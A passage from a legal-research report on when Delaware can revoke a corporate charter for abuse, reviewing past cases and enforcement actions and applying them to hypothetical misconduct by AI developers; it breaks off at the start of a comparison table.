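Repeating a trivial violation does not turn it into abuse of a charter. A Tennessee trial court revoked the charter of a Nashville baseball club for repeatedly playing on Sundays, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1912, according to H2O. The supreme court reasoned that if the games did not justify even a misdemeanor indictment, they could not justify forfeiting a charter.

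A crime is not always necessary either. H2O contrasts the baseball case with that of the Independent Medical College in Illinois, which sold medical degrees to anyone willing to pay $25. The court revoked its charter in 1899 without finding that it had committed a crime. The college resembles the Decimo Club more than the Fifth Ward bar, because it used a corporate privilege to commit something close to a fraud on the public.

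### A segregationist group and its school boycott

H. Albert Young's 1954 suit against the National Association for the Advancement of White People tested whether a corporation could lose its charter for stirring up racial hatred. The group's charter described its aims as protecting constitutional rights, maintaining "American social customs" and keeping areas occupied by one race free from "encroachment" by others. That spring the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. In September, protests against the admission of eleven Black students closed the high school in Milford, Delaware.

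The group's president, Bryant Bowles, addressed a meeting at Harrington Airport on September 26. The school reopened the next day, and for the following three days only about a third of its students came. Young accused the group of intimidating school boards, organizing boycotts, holding meetings calculated to incite a riot and encouraging white parents to break the school attendance laws. The group replied that the protests had begun before it held any meeting in Delaware, and that it had come to prevent violence by organizing the opposition to integration.

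Marvel refused to dismiss the case, but the ruling concerned only whether Young could sue in his own name and did not settle what counts as abuse.

In considering Young's request for a preliminary injunction, Marvel quoted the two questions from *North River*. He wrote that judges were perhaps reluctant to take "a subjective position" on which unauthorized activities injure the public, and generally looked instead for "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". This narrows the New York test a good deal. A judge who follows it does not have to decide personally whether a company is bad for society, because a long record of fraud or lawbreaking is a more objective measure. A modern judge would probably be wary of relying on "immorality" alone.

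Marvel accepted that the group had urged the boycott and had taken an active part in an effort to cause violations of the attendance laws. He also thought its activities exceeded its charter powers. But the boycott had achieved its aim and no longer threatened attendance, so an injunction had nothing left to prevent. Young had not shown clear fraud in the handling of members' dues, and the record did not support a charge of threatened riot or sedition. The state therefore faced no irreparable injury, which it had to show to get an injunction.

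The breadth of Young's request also counted against him, since he wanted to stop everything the group did. Four years later, Craven asked only for an end to illegal sales, and Seitz counted it in Craven's favor that the order would not forbid anything lawful.

Marvel was even more cautious because the case involved free speech. Young conceded that the group's officers had a constitutional right to speak and assemble as individuals, but he argued that they should not be able to use a corporation to shield themselves from personal liability. Marvel saw a danger in that argument. When a state prosecutes individuals, the judge has to consider their constitutional rights at once. Shutting down the organization through which they speak may suppress the same liberties indirectly, at least when the group does not create a "clear and present danger" or break a criminal libel law. He contrasted an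 Illinois case against a similar group, the White Circle League, in which the state had charged a violation of a criminal libel statute. Young could point to no such violation in the Delaware group's publications.

Because the ruling was preliminary, Marvel never decided that the group's conduct fell short of abuse. The case is still the closest Delaware has come to testing whether serious social harm amounts to abuse, and Marvel's reluctance to judge "controversial words and actions" suggests that it usually does not.

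### Law breakers and the Massey mine disaster

People who favor wider use of revocation often cite a sentence from *In re Massey Energy* (2011), in which then-Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote that Delaware law does not charter law breakers. H2O links the remark to section 284. But the case was a dispute between stockholders and directors, and the Attorney General had no part in it.

An explosion at the coal company Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers in April 2010. Stockholders then brought derivative claims, which are claims made on the company's behalf, usually because its own directors are accused. They alleged that Massey's leaders had chronically disregarded safety rules, leading to nearly $27 million in assessed violations, and had failed to fix the mines. When Massey agreed to merge with Alpha Natural Resources, the claims were due to pass to Alpha with Massey's other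 assets. The stockholders asked for an injunction because they believed the directors had sold the company without getting anything for claims worth more than $1 billion.

Strine therefore had to consider whether the claims had any substance. He thought the defendants were unrealistic to argue that the claims would fail at even the first stage of a lawsuit. A Delaware corporation may pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so directors who knowingly cause it to break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if they sincerely believe that the fines will cost less than compliance. In this argument, the remark about law breakers rules out the defense that directors were only trying to make money for stockholders.

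The judge still refused to stop the merger, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the ruling, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. He did not think the directors had sold the company to escape the claims, and stockholders who disliked the terms could vote against them. The merger went through. In 2017 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the stockholders' suit in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, partly because they had lost the right to pursue the derivative claims when they gave up their Massey shares.

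Strine's reasoning helps an Attorney General with the first question from *North River*. If a charter permits only lawful activity, a company that deliberately makes money by breaking the law is acting outside its powers. But he did not consider how much lawbreaking justifies revocation. Almost every large company breaks some regulation in a given year, and nobody takes *Massey* to mean they should all lose their charters.

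### What the state has had to prove

The cases fall into groups according to what the state proved, and the results differ between them.

| What the state showed | Defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about the kind of corporation | Decimo Club (Delaware, 1928) | Charter revoked |
| Sale of medical degrees for $25 | Independent Medical College (Illinois, 1899) | Charter revoked |
| Surrender of control to an unlawful combination | North River Sugar Refining (New York, 1890) | Company dissolved |
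| Repeated illegal liquor sales | Fifth Ward Republican Club (Delaware, 1958) | Narrow preliminary injunction granted, charter left for later |
| Repeated Sunday baseball | Nashville baseball club (Tennessee, 1912) | Revocation reversed on appeal |
| Racial agitation and a boycott that had ended | National Association for the Advancement of White People (Delaware, 1954) | Preliminary injunction refused |

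Deception has been the strongest ground because a judge can compare the charter with what the corporation actually does, without weighing the corporation's benefits to society against its harms. Repeated crime is the next strongest, provided that the crimes are serious and have continued until recently. It was the basis for the court's 2018 revocation of Backpage.com's charter, over advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Social harm has been by far the weakest ground.

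Abuse of a charter in Delaware can fairly be summarized as a clear and serious misuse of corporate powers that harms or threatens the public, usually shown by fraud or lawbreaking over a sustained period, though no Delaware judge has used exactly those words. Marvel wrote that courts "generally" look for a sustained course of such conduct, which leaves room for exceptions, and the statute does not require a minimum number of violations.

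### Where an AI developer's conduct would fall

None of these cases involved a dangerous technology, so the conclusions below are inferences, and a court could disagree with them. They also assume an ordinary charter that allows any lawful activity. A company whose charter contains a safety clause could exceed its powers by breaking that clause, even if it broke no other law.

**Reckless but lawful development.** Suppose a company releases a model that its own staff believe could help someone build a biological weapon, and no statute forbids the release. The Attorney General could rely on *North River*, where the court was willing to act against conduct that only threatened the public, and on the case of the Illinois medical college, which lost its charter without a finding of crime. One could also argue that the state does not grant corporate privileges, especially limited liability, so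 that investors can profit from risking other people's lives.

A revocation suit based on recklessness alone would very likely fail. The Attorney General first has to show that the company exceeded or abused its powers, and a charter for "any lawful act or activity" permits lawful conduct even when it is unwise. Delaware's constitution does not include Kentucky's separate ground for corporations that become detrimental to the public. The judge would also have to decide how much risk from AI is too much, which is the sort of subjective judgment that Marvel said courts avoid. If the case concerned published research or the text a model produces, the company would probably raise free speech as well.

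Such a company's conduct may turn out to be unlawful, though. If it had told customers or regulators that its model passed safety tests when it knew the model had not, the Attorney General could allege fraud, and a series of such statements would come much closer to the sustained course that Marvel described. An investigator would do well to compare what the company said about its risks with what its staff knew.

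**A single serious incident.** If an AI agent disabled a regional power grid and people died, the harm would be enormous, and clearly not formal or incidental. But an accident does not show that the company misused its charter, any more than a plane crash shows that an airline did. Even if the company had broken a law, one violation is hard to describe as a sustained course of conduct, and Seitz thought four old violations were too few to justify a temporary order.

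Courts also consider whether the misconduct is likely to recur. According to H2O, a New York court found fraud in Donald Trump's businesses in 2024 but declined to dissolve them because it saw little risk of further fraud. A developer that withdrew the agent, replaced the responsible managers and accepted outside monitoring would likewise argue that its misconduct was unlikely to recur.

The Attorney General would respond by examining the company's conduct before the incident. The explosion at Upper Big Branch was one event, but the stockholders' case against Massey's directors depended on years of alleged safety violations before it. Investigators might find that an AI developer had skipped required tests for a year, or had hidden earlier failures from a regulator. The disaster would then be evidence of how serious a long-running abuse had been. Without such a history, the Attorney General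 would have to persuade the court that requiring a sustained course of abuse makes no sense when the first violation could kill thousands of people. That argument is reasonable, and Marvel's "generally" leaves room for it, but a judge would have to go beyond all of the Delaware cases to accept it.

**Repeated breach of a safety statute** is the most promising case for revocation. Suppose the law requires developers to test powerful models before release and to report dangerous results, and a company repeatedly releases models without doing either. *Craven* supports treating continued serious violations as misuse. If executives had decided that paying fines was cheaper than testing, Strine's reasoning in *Massey* would also apply, since the company would be knowingly breaking the law for profit. The company could not easily blame individual employees, because Seitz treated Smith's offenses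 as the club's own.

The company would first argue that its violations were minor. Late reports and incomplete forms would look more like Sunday baseball than like a gambling house. The company could also point out that Seitz wrote about *criminal* violations, while a safety statute might impose only civil penalties. Marvel's phrase, "violations of statutory law", is broader and would cover both. A judge would probably care more about whether the company had ignored a rule that protects lives than about whether the penalty was called civil or criminal.

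A second defense would be that the company does a great deal of lawful work. The Fifth Ward club apparently did little except sell drinks, whereas a large AI developer might have millions of customers using its products legally. The French Lick hotel case suggests that a lawful business does not excuse a serious illegal one. Still, the court has discretion, and the more useful the rest of the company is, the more attractive the court would find an order limited to the illegal releases.

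An AI safety statute might come from Congress or another state. Violating it should still be able to count as abuse, because Section 284 does not limit abuse to violations of Delaware law, and the safety rules in *Massey* were federal. The Delaware judges, however, were dealing mainly with Delaware's own laws. A Delaware official would also have to decide whether to punish breaches of rules that another government wrote and usually enforces. *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan 2012) argues that this division of labor between the states and the federal government helps to explain why criminal penalties deter corporations too little. It proposes that Congress let federal courts revoke the charters of corporations that are repeatedly convicted of certain crimes. Under present law, an AI developer that repeatedly violated a federal safety statute could keep its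 Delaware charter for as long as Delaware's Attorney General chose not to sue.

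## Which companies have lost their charters

Since 2018, Delaware's Attorney General has asked the Court of Chancery to end at least 19 companies for abusing or misusing their legal form, and the court has ordered an end to at least 15. Most of the 15 were shells, companies that hold property or move money but have little business of their own. The best-known business among them, the advertising website Backpage, had already shut down. Only three were corporations, which lost their charters under section 284. The other 12 were limited liability companies, over which the Attorney General had no comparable power until August 2018.

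### The 2018 law on LLCs

Section 18-112 of the LLC Act lets the Court of Chancery cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for "abuse or misuse of its limited liability company powers, privileges or existence" (LegalFix, *§ 18-112 Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings*, 2019). It works much like section 284 but omits nonuse, so the court can't cancel an LLC's certificate under this section just because the LLC has never done anything. Section 17-112 is the matching provision for limited partnerships (LegalFix, *§ 17-112 Judicial cancellation of certificate of limited partnership; proceedings*, 2019).

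The legislature passed the new section with no opposing votes as part of a longer bill, and the section took effect together with the rewritten section 284. The synopsis on Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *SB 183* (2018), gives no specific reason for adding the section. The bill as a whole was one of the periodic updates that keep the LLC Act current and "maintain its national preeminence".

The likely reason is that the gap in the law had become embarrassing. The public broadcaster WHYY reported in *Delaware AG Matt Denn files complaint against Backpage.com* that Delaware had more than 800,000 LLCs, which brought the state $273.8 million in one fiscal year. LLC owners can remain anonymous, and critics argued that criminals were exploiting this. Federal prosecutors had accused Paul Manafort, who chaired Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, of laundering money through nine Delaware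 entities.

In 2017 a state representative, John Kowalko, proposed a bill to deny use of the LLC Act to people and nations that federal agencies had identified as threats. A House committee set it aside after another member objected that it had not gone through the customary vetting by the state bar association's corporation-law section. The Delaware Coalition for Open Government's *Petition to the Delaware Attorney General* (2018), which eight civic groups signed, criticized the influence this custom gives to corporate lawyers. The groups wanted an independent counsel to study how the LLC Act helps criminals. They did not ask for the revocation of any particular company, but they cited two LLCs under federal sanctions, 200G PSA Holdings and Agusta Grand I, as examples of abuse. The Attorney General sued both about 14 months later.

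### Backpage

Backpage carried advertisements for prostitution. In 2018 the federal government shut down the site and charged seven of its executives. Its former chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to money laundering and conspiracy to facilitate prostitution. The company still renewed its Delaware registration on June 28 of that year, and the state continued to list it as in "good standing". After advocates objected and WHYY reported the renewal, then-Attorney General Matt Denn announced that he would use the new law.

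Denn filed the complaint in November 2018 against Backpage.com, LLC and three related LLCs. All four had already pleaded guilty to crimes that included human trafficking and conspiracy to launder money. Denn called the pleas "proof" that the companies had abused their powers and "their very existences", so his office did not have to prove the underlying facts itself.

On June 11, 2019, after negotiations with the state, the companies accepted a consent judgment under which they would lose their certificates of formation. By then Backpage had stopped operating and had agreed to forfeit its assets to the federal government, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019).

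The U.S. Attorney for Arizona, who was prosecuting the companies and their principals, asked Delaware to delay the cancellation until the criminal cases and related claims by third parties were over. The judgment therefore set the cancellation for 31 days after those cases ended.

Denn's successor, Kathy Jennings, said the case set a precedent for companies "largely used to promote criminal activity". But it is a weak precedent for a disputed case, because the parties had agreed on the result and the judge did not have to decide what counts as abuse. The Attorney General can also be the last to act. In this case, federal prosecutors had already closed the business, and Delaware then made sure that nobody could use its legal entity again.

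### How the state finds companies to sue

The Attorney General's next suits came out of a new screening system. Every Delaware company needs a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for it. Since January 1, 2019, agents have had to follow the Delaware Department of State's *Registered Agent Customer Entity Verification Requirements* (2018). An agent must take reasonable steps to verify who its customers are. Before doing any work for them, it must also check their names against the lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the U.S. Treasury office that administers sanctions. It must recheck its entire customer list at least every three months. Some agents asked to rely on checks by a "Trusted Law Firm", but the department refused because verification is the agent's own job.

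In its announcement *New Regulations Mandate Enhanced Screening of Business Entities Formed in Delaware* (2018), the Department of State said that companies tied to newly sanctioned people would be "flagged and ultimately dissolved". The regulation itself does not mention the Attorney General or explain how the companies would be dissolved. In practice, the Department refers companies to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue.

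These referrals can extend beyond sanctions. The department's 2019 referrals included Manafort's companies, and the case against them was based on criminal convictions. But the routine checks only compare names with a list, so they would not flag an AI developer for releasing a dangerous model. A suit against such a developer would have to begin with an outside complaint or an investigation by the Attorney General's own staff.

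### Fifteen entities in one day

On September 19, 2019, Jennings filed six complaints against 11 LLCs and four corporations. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019) sets out the grounds for each.

Eight of the 15 companies belonged to people who had pleaded guilty to federal crimes. Manafort and his associate Richard Gates had used six of them to hide millions of dollars in income from Ukraine. Trump's former lawyer, Michael Cohen, owned the other two. He used Essential Consultants LLC to pay $130,000 to an adult film actress who said she had been involved with Trump. He planned to use Resolution Consultants LLC for a similar payment but canceled it, and the planned payment was part of the grounds for seeking to dissolve that company.

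The remaining seven were on OFAC's sanctions list. Four had links to Goldpharma, a website that prosecutors accused of illegally sending prescription drugs to the United States. Two had links to Tareck El Aissami, a former vice president of Venezuela whom the Treasury had sanctioned as a drug trafficker. The last, Masters International Inc., had been under sanctions since 2009 for undermining democracy in Zimbabwe, so it kept its charter for a decade after being listed.

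The state apparently thought it needed to allege little against 200G PSA Holdings, one of the two Venezuelan-linked companies. Delaware Attorney General Jennings argued in the *Verified Complaint* (2019) that the sanctions listing, together with the company's failure to appoint a registered agent, "proves" abuse. She accused the company of "acts of fraud, immorality, or violations of statutory law". Vice Chancellor Marvel had used nearly the same phrase in 1954, but wrote of "a sustained course" of such conduct.

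No criminal court had convicted the company or its owners, whom Jennings described as "alleged drug traffickers". Federal officials can impose a sanctions listing without a trial. Jennings also attached a recommendation made to a federal judge in Florida in a civil suit, in which victims of a Colombian guerrilla group sought to collect $318 million from one owner's assets. That case was under appeal. If a Delaware court accepted this reasoning in a contested case, the Treasury could in effect decide whether a company had abused its charter, though a judge might well require more evidence.

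### How the cases ended

On October 1, 2020, the Court of Chancery dissolved both of Cohen's LLCs on terms he had agreed with the state, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Cohen LLC revocations* (2020).

Manafort and Gates did not respond to the suit in more than 13 months, so the court entered a default judgment on October 23, 2020. Before Jennings sued, the state had already canceled or voided three of their six companies, one of them in 2014, for failing to pay taxes or appoint a registered agent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020) quotes Jennings as saying that the ruling ensured the companies "can never again be used in such schemes". The ruling made a real difference for the two that were corporations, because section 312 bars them from revival.

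The court later canceled three of the four Goldpharma companies, including one corporation, Water Hill Corp. WGMD's *DOJ’s Fraud Division Secure Revocations Against Cartel & Trafficking-linked Business Entities*, an undated report from a local radio station, places the hearing on November 22. The year must be 2021 or later, because the report mentions a September 2020 agreement between OFAC and the state, and November 22, 2020 was a Sunday. Two other companies had to wait until their assets were sold and the proceeds distributed, which can take years even for a shell company. Oyster Investments LLC owned beachfront property in Florida worth $1 million to $1.5 million, and 200G PSA Holdings owned a private airplane.

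| Entities | Operating business or shell | Earlier conviction or sanction | Contested? | Time from complaint to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage.com, LLC and three related LLCs | Business that had closed | Guilty pleas by all four | No, consent judgment | About 7 months, with cancellation postponed |
| Two Cohen LLCs | Shells | Owner's guilty plea | No, agreed judgment | 12 months |
| Six Manafort and Gates entities | Shells | Owners' guilty pleas and a jury verdict against Manafort | No, default judgment | 13 months |
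| Water Hill Corp., SMILEPAYMENTS LLC, Smile Technologies S.A. LLC | Used to launder money | Sanctions, and operators under indictment | No defense reported | At least 26 months |
| Oyster Investments LLC, 200G PSA Holdings LLC | Held property or an airplane | Sanctions | No defense reported | Cancellation awaiting sale of assets |
| Agusta Grand I LLC, Masters International Inc. | Not known | Sanctions | Not known | No announced outcome |

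In every case, a federal or state authority had acted against the company or its owners before Delaware sued. None of the companies with a known outcome is reported to have contested the suit, but the agreed and default judgments still took seven to 13 months. A company with good lawyers and a business to protect could presumably make a suit last much longer.

### Charters that lapse for unpaid tax

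Delaware ends far more charters over unpaid franchise tax than over abuse. The tax process is administrative. The Attorney General does not have to sue, no judge has to find wrongdoing, and the company can usually revive its charter. Counting these cases can make revocation for abuse look more common than it is.

Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 395* (1947) lists several hundred corporations whose charters Governor Walter Bacon declared repealed in a single proclamation, because the tax commissioner had reported that they had not paid taxes for two years. The list runs from the A. B. Powell Co. to the Zephyr Equipment Corporation and includes steel companies, poultry farms, a university and the Sixth Ward Republican Club. Many had probably just stopped doing business.

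Losing a charter over unpaid tax can be harsher in one respect than losing it for abuse, because a corporation that loses its charter for abuse still has the usual period for winding up. In *Rivera v. Angkor Capital Ltd* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a corporation whose charter had become void under section 510, the current provision on unpaid franchise tax, does not count as dissolved and so has no winding-up period. The corporation therefore lacked the power to continue its lawsuit. The court in *Townsend* (1918) was less strict, treating a company in a similar position as still existing for winding up.

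A company with no business left can still be worth money because it might be revived. *In re Forum Mobile, Inc* (Laster, 2021) described a defunct corporation whose only value was that investors could still trade its shares. Another company wanted control of it so that a new business could merge into it and acquire tradable shares. Revocation prevents such reuse, which helps to explain why Jennings pursued Manafort companies that had already lapsed.

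### The petition against Massey Energy

The best-documented request to revoke a large company's charter concerned the coal company Massey Energy, after the disaster at its mine. On September 16, 2011, three advocacy groups were due to meet staff of then Attorney General Beau Biden and deliver a petition with 35,000 names (Free Speech For People, *Delaware Attorney General Asked to Revoke Massey Energy’s Corporate Charter*, 2011). Two of the groups asked Biden in a letter to investigate Massey and its Delaware subsidiaries for "repeated and sustained violations of law" (Free Speech For People, *Request to Investigate Revocation of Massey Energy Company Corporate Charters*, posted in 2014).

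The petitioners had a stronger case than most, given Massey's safety record and Strine's remark about law breakers in the stockholders' suit. Common Dreams (2011), a progressive news site, reported that a spokesman for Biden's office said the petition was "under review". The office does not seem to have announced a decision or sued afterward.

Biden may have had practical reasons to hold back. By then, Massey was a wholly owned subsidiary of Alpha Natural Resources, another Delaware corporation. If the court had revoked Massey's charter, any assets left after its debts were paid would have gone to Alpha, which could have kept mining through another subsidiary. Alpha could also have argued that the managers responsible for the violations no longer ran the mines. But the office gave no public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff found the evidence too weak, thought revocation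 would be pointless, or let the matter drop.

### Whether a large company has ever lost its charter

Delaware appears never to have revoked the charter of a large, solvent business for abuse when the business fought the case. The closest example is the Decimo Club, which was still operating when it contested the state's suit and lost, but it was much smaller than a modern technology company. The companies that have lost their charters or certificates since 2018 had closed, had criminal owners or were under sanctions.

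This answer comes from a limited search, so there may well be other small cases. For the years since 2018, it relies on the Attorney General's press releases, a few published complaints and news reports, all found through a small number of web searches, including one for news from 2026. The search did not cover the Court of Chancery's docket, where a suit that the office never publicized would appear. For earlier decades, the answer relies on the few published opinions, without a systematic search for petitions against companies other than Massey. The search is much less likely to have missed a judgment ending a major company, because that would have been national news.

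Jennings has used other methods with AI companies. In October 2026, Delaware joined other states in filing a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.AI. The states raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and asked for protections for children, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). Jennings did not announce a suit to revoke the company's charter.

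## Orders that restrain a corporation without ending it

The Court of Chancery can order a corporation to stop one activity without restricting the rest of its business, as Seitz did when he banned the Fifth Ward club's illegal liquor sales. The Attorney General can also use subpoenas, fines and consumer-protection orders, which are unrelated to the charter. These remedies are more realistic than revocation for most misconduct, but they do little about a company whose products are dangerous but lawful and honestly sold.

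### Unauthorized business

Under Section 124 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, an act outside a corporation's powers is not invalid for that reason, so a lender who financed a project outside the charter can still collect the debt. But a stockholder can cite the lack of power in a suit to stop the act, and the corporation can cite it in a suit against the directors or officers responsible. Under Section 124(3), the Attorney General can also cite it in a proceeding to dissolve the corporation or to enjoin it from "the transaction of unauthorized business".

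Section 124(3) does not clearly give the Attorney General a right to sue. Read literally, it only preserves an argument for a suit that the Attorney General can bring on some other basis. Section 284 provides that basis for a suit to end the corporation, but the General Corporation Law does not seem to have a matching section for a separate injunction suit. The *Ultra vires* section of the Code of the District of Columbia is similar but avoids this problem by naming the separate section under which the District's Attorney General proceeds.

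The Delaware Attorney General can probably sue for an injunction alone. Section 124 mentions such a suit, which the legislature would have had no reason to do if nobody could bring one. The section refers to stockholders' suits in the same way, and stockholders do bring them. The Attorney General also keeps the office's common-law powers, and American courts were granting injunctions of this kind in the nineteenth century. In 1874, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court granted that state's attorney general an injunction to stop railroads from charging more than state law allowed.

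The Delaware cases on abuse don't settle whether the Attorney General can seek an injunction without also suing to revoke the charter, because Young and Craven both sought revocation as well as an injunction. A cautious Attorney General would request both.

An injunction also has to come before the transaction is completed. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute* (2012), a law firm's note on *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau*, explains that section 124 protects some completed transactions from challenges that the corporation lacked the power to make them, but does not limit suits against directors for breach of their duties. A commentator at Widener Law discussed what appears to be the same ruling, in which the court refused to undo a merger that a stockholder said violated the company's charter, because the stockholder had not tried to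 stop it beforehand. By the same logic, the Attorney General could stop unauthorized business but could not have it declared void afterward.

### Injunctions within a revocation suit

The Attorney General has a stronger legal basis for an injunction when asking for it as part of a revocation suit. Under section 283 of the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery can issue injunctions in any proceeding under the subchapter on dissolution, which includes section 284, the revocation provision. (Older opinions, including Marvel's, use the number 283 for that provision.) Section 124 is in a different subchapter, so an Attorney General who sued for an injunction alone would have to rely on the court's general powers in equity.

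Under section 283, a judge who found that a company had abused its charter but thought revocation excessive could probably forbid the abuse permanently and let the company continue. The section's wording is broad enough to allow this, and revocation is discretionary. No Delaware judge appears to have done this in a published opinion.

To restrain a corporation before final judgment, the Attorney General has to show more than a breach of the charter. Marvel thought the segregationist group had exceeded its powers, yet he refused a preliminary injunction because the state did not face irreparable injury.

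### Subpoenas and consumer fraud

The Attorney General can gather evidence before deciding which order to seek. Under sections 2504(4) and 2508(a) of title 29 of the Delaware Code, the Attorney General can subpoena witnesses and documents, and any assistant can put witnesses under oath. Neither section requires a judge's permission or a pending lawsuit. The investigation must concern "the public peace, safety and justice", which would cover a dangerous AI model.

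The Delaware Code's *Consumer Fraud* subchapter in title 6 gives the Attorney General a second set of powers. It prohibits deception, unfair practices and the concealment of important facts in connection with selling or advertising merchandise. Merchandise includes services and intangibles, so a chatbot subscription counts. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone believed a false claim or lost money. If a developer advertised a chatbot as unable to give instructions for making weapons, and the developer's staff knew otherwise, the advertisement alone could violate the law.

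A practice is unfair, even if it deceives no one, when it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test is about as close as the consumer laws come to letting the Attorney General challenge a product simply because it is dangerous. But the injury must be to consumers, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product. A model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use may not involve a sale. The law also exempts practices that are subject to, and comply with, the rules of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency.

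To investigate consumer fraud, the Attorney General can ask a judge to authorize an investigative demand. The company can object that the demand is unreasonable or covers privileged material. The judge can examine the Attorney General's evidence in private, which might protect an employee who reported the company.

If the company does not respond, the court can hold it in contempt or fine it. It can also suspend or annul the company's charter under section 2520(3) of title 6, and the Attorney General would not have to prove abuse under section 284. The Superior Court could make that order if one of its judges had authorized the demand. Because the provision is meant to get answers, a judge would almost certainly try a direct order and fines first.

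The Director of Consumer Protection, an official in the Attorney General's department, can act even faster. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Titles 6 and 29 of the Delaware Code* (2024), the Director can order a company to stop an unlawful practice at once, without a judge's prior approval, if the practice immediately threatens the public interest. The order expires if the company requests a hearing in writing and does not get one within 15 business days.

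The Delaware Code's *Violation of order or injunction; penalty* provision sets higher fines for companies that break an order or a settlement.

| Power | Statute | What the Attorney General or Director needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | 29 Del. C. §§ 2504(4), 2508(a) | A matter of public peace, safety and justice | Testimony and documents |
| Investigative demand | 6 Del. C. §§ 2514, 2520 | Reason to believe that the company has broken or will break the law, and a judge's order | Sworn reports, answers and records |
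| Injunction or refunds | 6 Del. C. §§ 2522, 2523 | A violation, or for an injunction an impending one | An order to stop, return money or freeze assets |
| Receiver | 6 Del. C. § 2524 | Substantial and willful violations | Control of property acquired through the unlawful practice |
| Court penalty | 6 Del. C. § 2522(b) | A willful violation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Administrative penalty | 29 Del. C. § 2524(b) | A willful violation, after a hearing | Up to $5,000 per violation |
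| Penalty for breaking an order or settlement | 29 Del. C. § 2526 | A willful breach | Up to $25,000 per violation |

A company willfully violates the consumer-fraud law if it knew or should have known that its conduct was of the kind the law prohibits, so the Attorney General does not have to prove that it lied deliberately. The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of 1,000 misled subscribers, the maximum would be $10 million. A developer that spends billions on computing could pay that without changing its plans, and would probably worry more about an injunction.

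### Is revocation too drastic to be a credible threat?

Ending a large AI developer would hurt innocent customers, employees and creditors. The company's lawyers would expect a judge to look for a milder remedy, so they might advise it to ignore a threat to end it. Two New York cases suggest that they would often be right.

In August 2020 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871. She accused its leaders, above all Wayne LaPierre, of spending its money on themselves. The group had allegedly paid more than $1 million over four years for private flights that LaPierre was not on. In March 2022 a Manhattan judge threw out the dissolution claims before trial, ruling that James's allegations would not justify dissolution even if they were all true (*People of the State of New York v. National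 Rifle Association*, FindLaw).

The judge applied the sugar trust case's test of public harm, but the alleged victims were mainly the NRA itself, its members and its donors. James had not claimed that the NRA existed mainly to carry out the misconduct, or that it could not continue its lawful work under new leaders. The judge was also reluctant to close an advocacy group with millions of members, because doing so might restrict the members' freedom of speech and association. James's other claims were enough to deal with the problem, and most went ahead. A jury later found against LaPierre. An appeals court upheld the verdict, along with $4.4 million in damages and a ten-year ban from the group's leadership, according to Law360's *Ex-NRA Chief LaPierre Loses Appeal Of $4.4M Fine, Ban*.

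James's civil fraud case against Donald Trump came closer to ending companies. In September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron found Trump, his sons and other defendants liable for exaggerating Trump's wealth to banks and insurers. Engoron ordered the cancellation of their companies' New York business certificates and planned for receivers to dissolve the companies. An appeals court suspended that part of the ruling, and Engoron withdrew it in February 2024. H2O attributes the withdrawal to the low risk of future fraud. That low risk depended on supervision by an independent monitor, who was already watching the business, and by an independent compliance director, whom Engoron ordered the business to add.

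In August 2025 an intermediate appeals court threw out the financial penalty, which had grown to about $500 million with interest, as excessive, but left in place the finding of fraud and the restrictions on the business. Trump appealed to New York's highest court, where the case was still pending in November 2026. *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Trump's lawyers want the whole case dismissed because the lenders were repaid in full and never complained. The 17 attorneys general replied that many states allow them to act against fraud without a complaint from those directly involved. The New York court's decision will not bind Delaware, and the business certificates are no longer the main issue.

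Courts can still dissolve a working business despite these cases. The court in the NRA case described widespread consumer fraud as a typical reason to do so. In 2021 a New York appeals court sided with James on her claim to dissolve Northern Leasing Systems, which had tricked people, many of them small business owners, into unfair leases for credit card equipment. An AI developer that systematically defrauded its customers would face a greater risk of dissolution than the NRA did.

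A corporation can also have reason to settle even when revocation is unlikely. Suppose revocation would destroy $100 billion of a developer's value, and its board thinks there is a 1% chance of revocation. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the company should accept a settlement that costs less than that. The suit could also hurt the company while it is pending, since lenders might ask for better terms and researchers might leave for a company with a more certain future.

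The evidence that such threats produce settlements is mixed. Backpage and Michael Cohen agreed to end their LLCs, but those companies had little left to lose. The NRA was a working organization, and instead of settling it filed for bankruptcy in Texas, while announcing that it was in its "strongest financial condition in years". LaPierre testified that it had filed because James was seeking dissolution, and the bankruptcy court dismissed the petition as a bad-faith attempt to gain an advantage in her case. Fourteen months after the bankruptcy filing, the threat of dissolution was gone. An Attorney General who asks for revocation therefore also needs a narrower claim that will survive if the judge rejects revocation.

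### A developer that breaks its own safety clause

Suppose a Delaware AI developer's charter allows any lawful business, with one exception. Until certain safeguards exist, the company may not train a model whose estimated risk of helping to cause mass deaths exceeds a stated threshold. Its safety staff report in writing that the next model will exceed the threshold. The safeguards are unfinished, but the board approves the training run because a competitor is ahead. No statute forbids the run, and nobody has been hurt.

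| | Section 284 suit | Injunction against unauthorized business | Negotiated decree |
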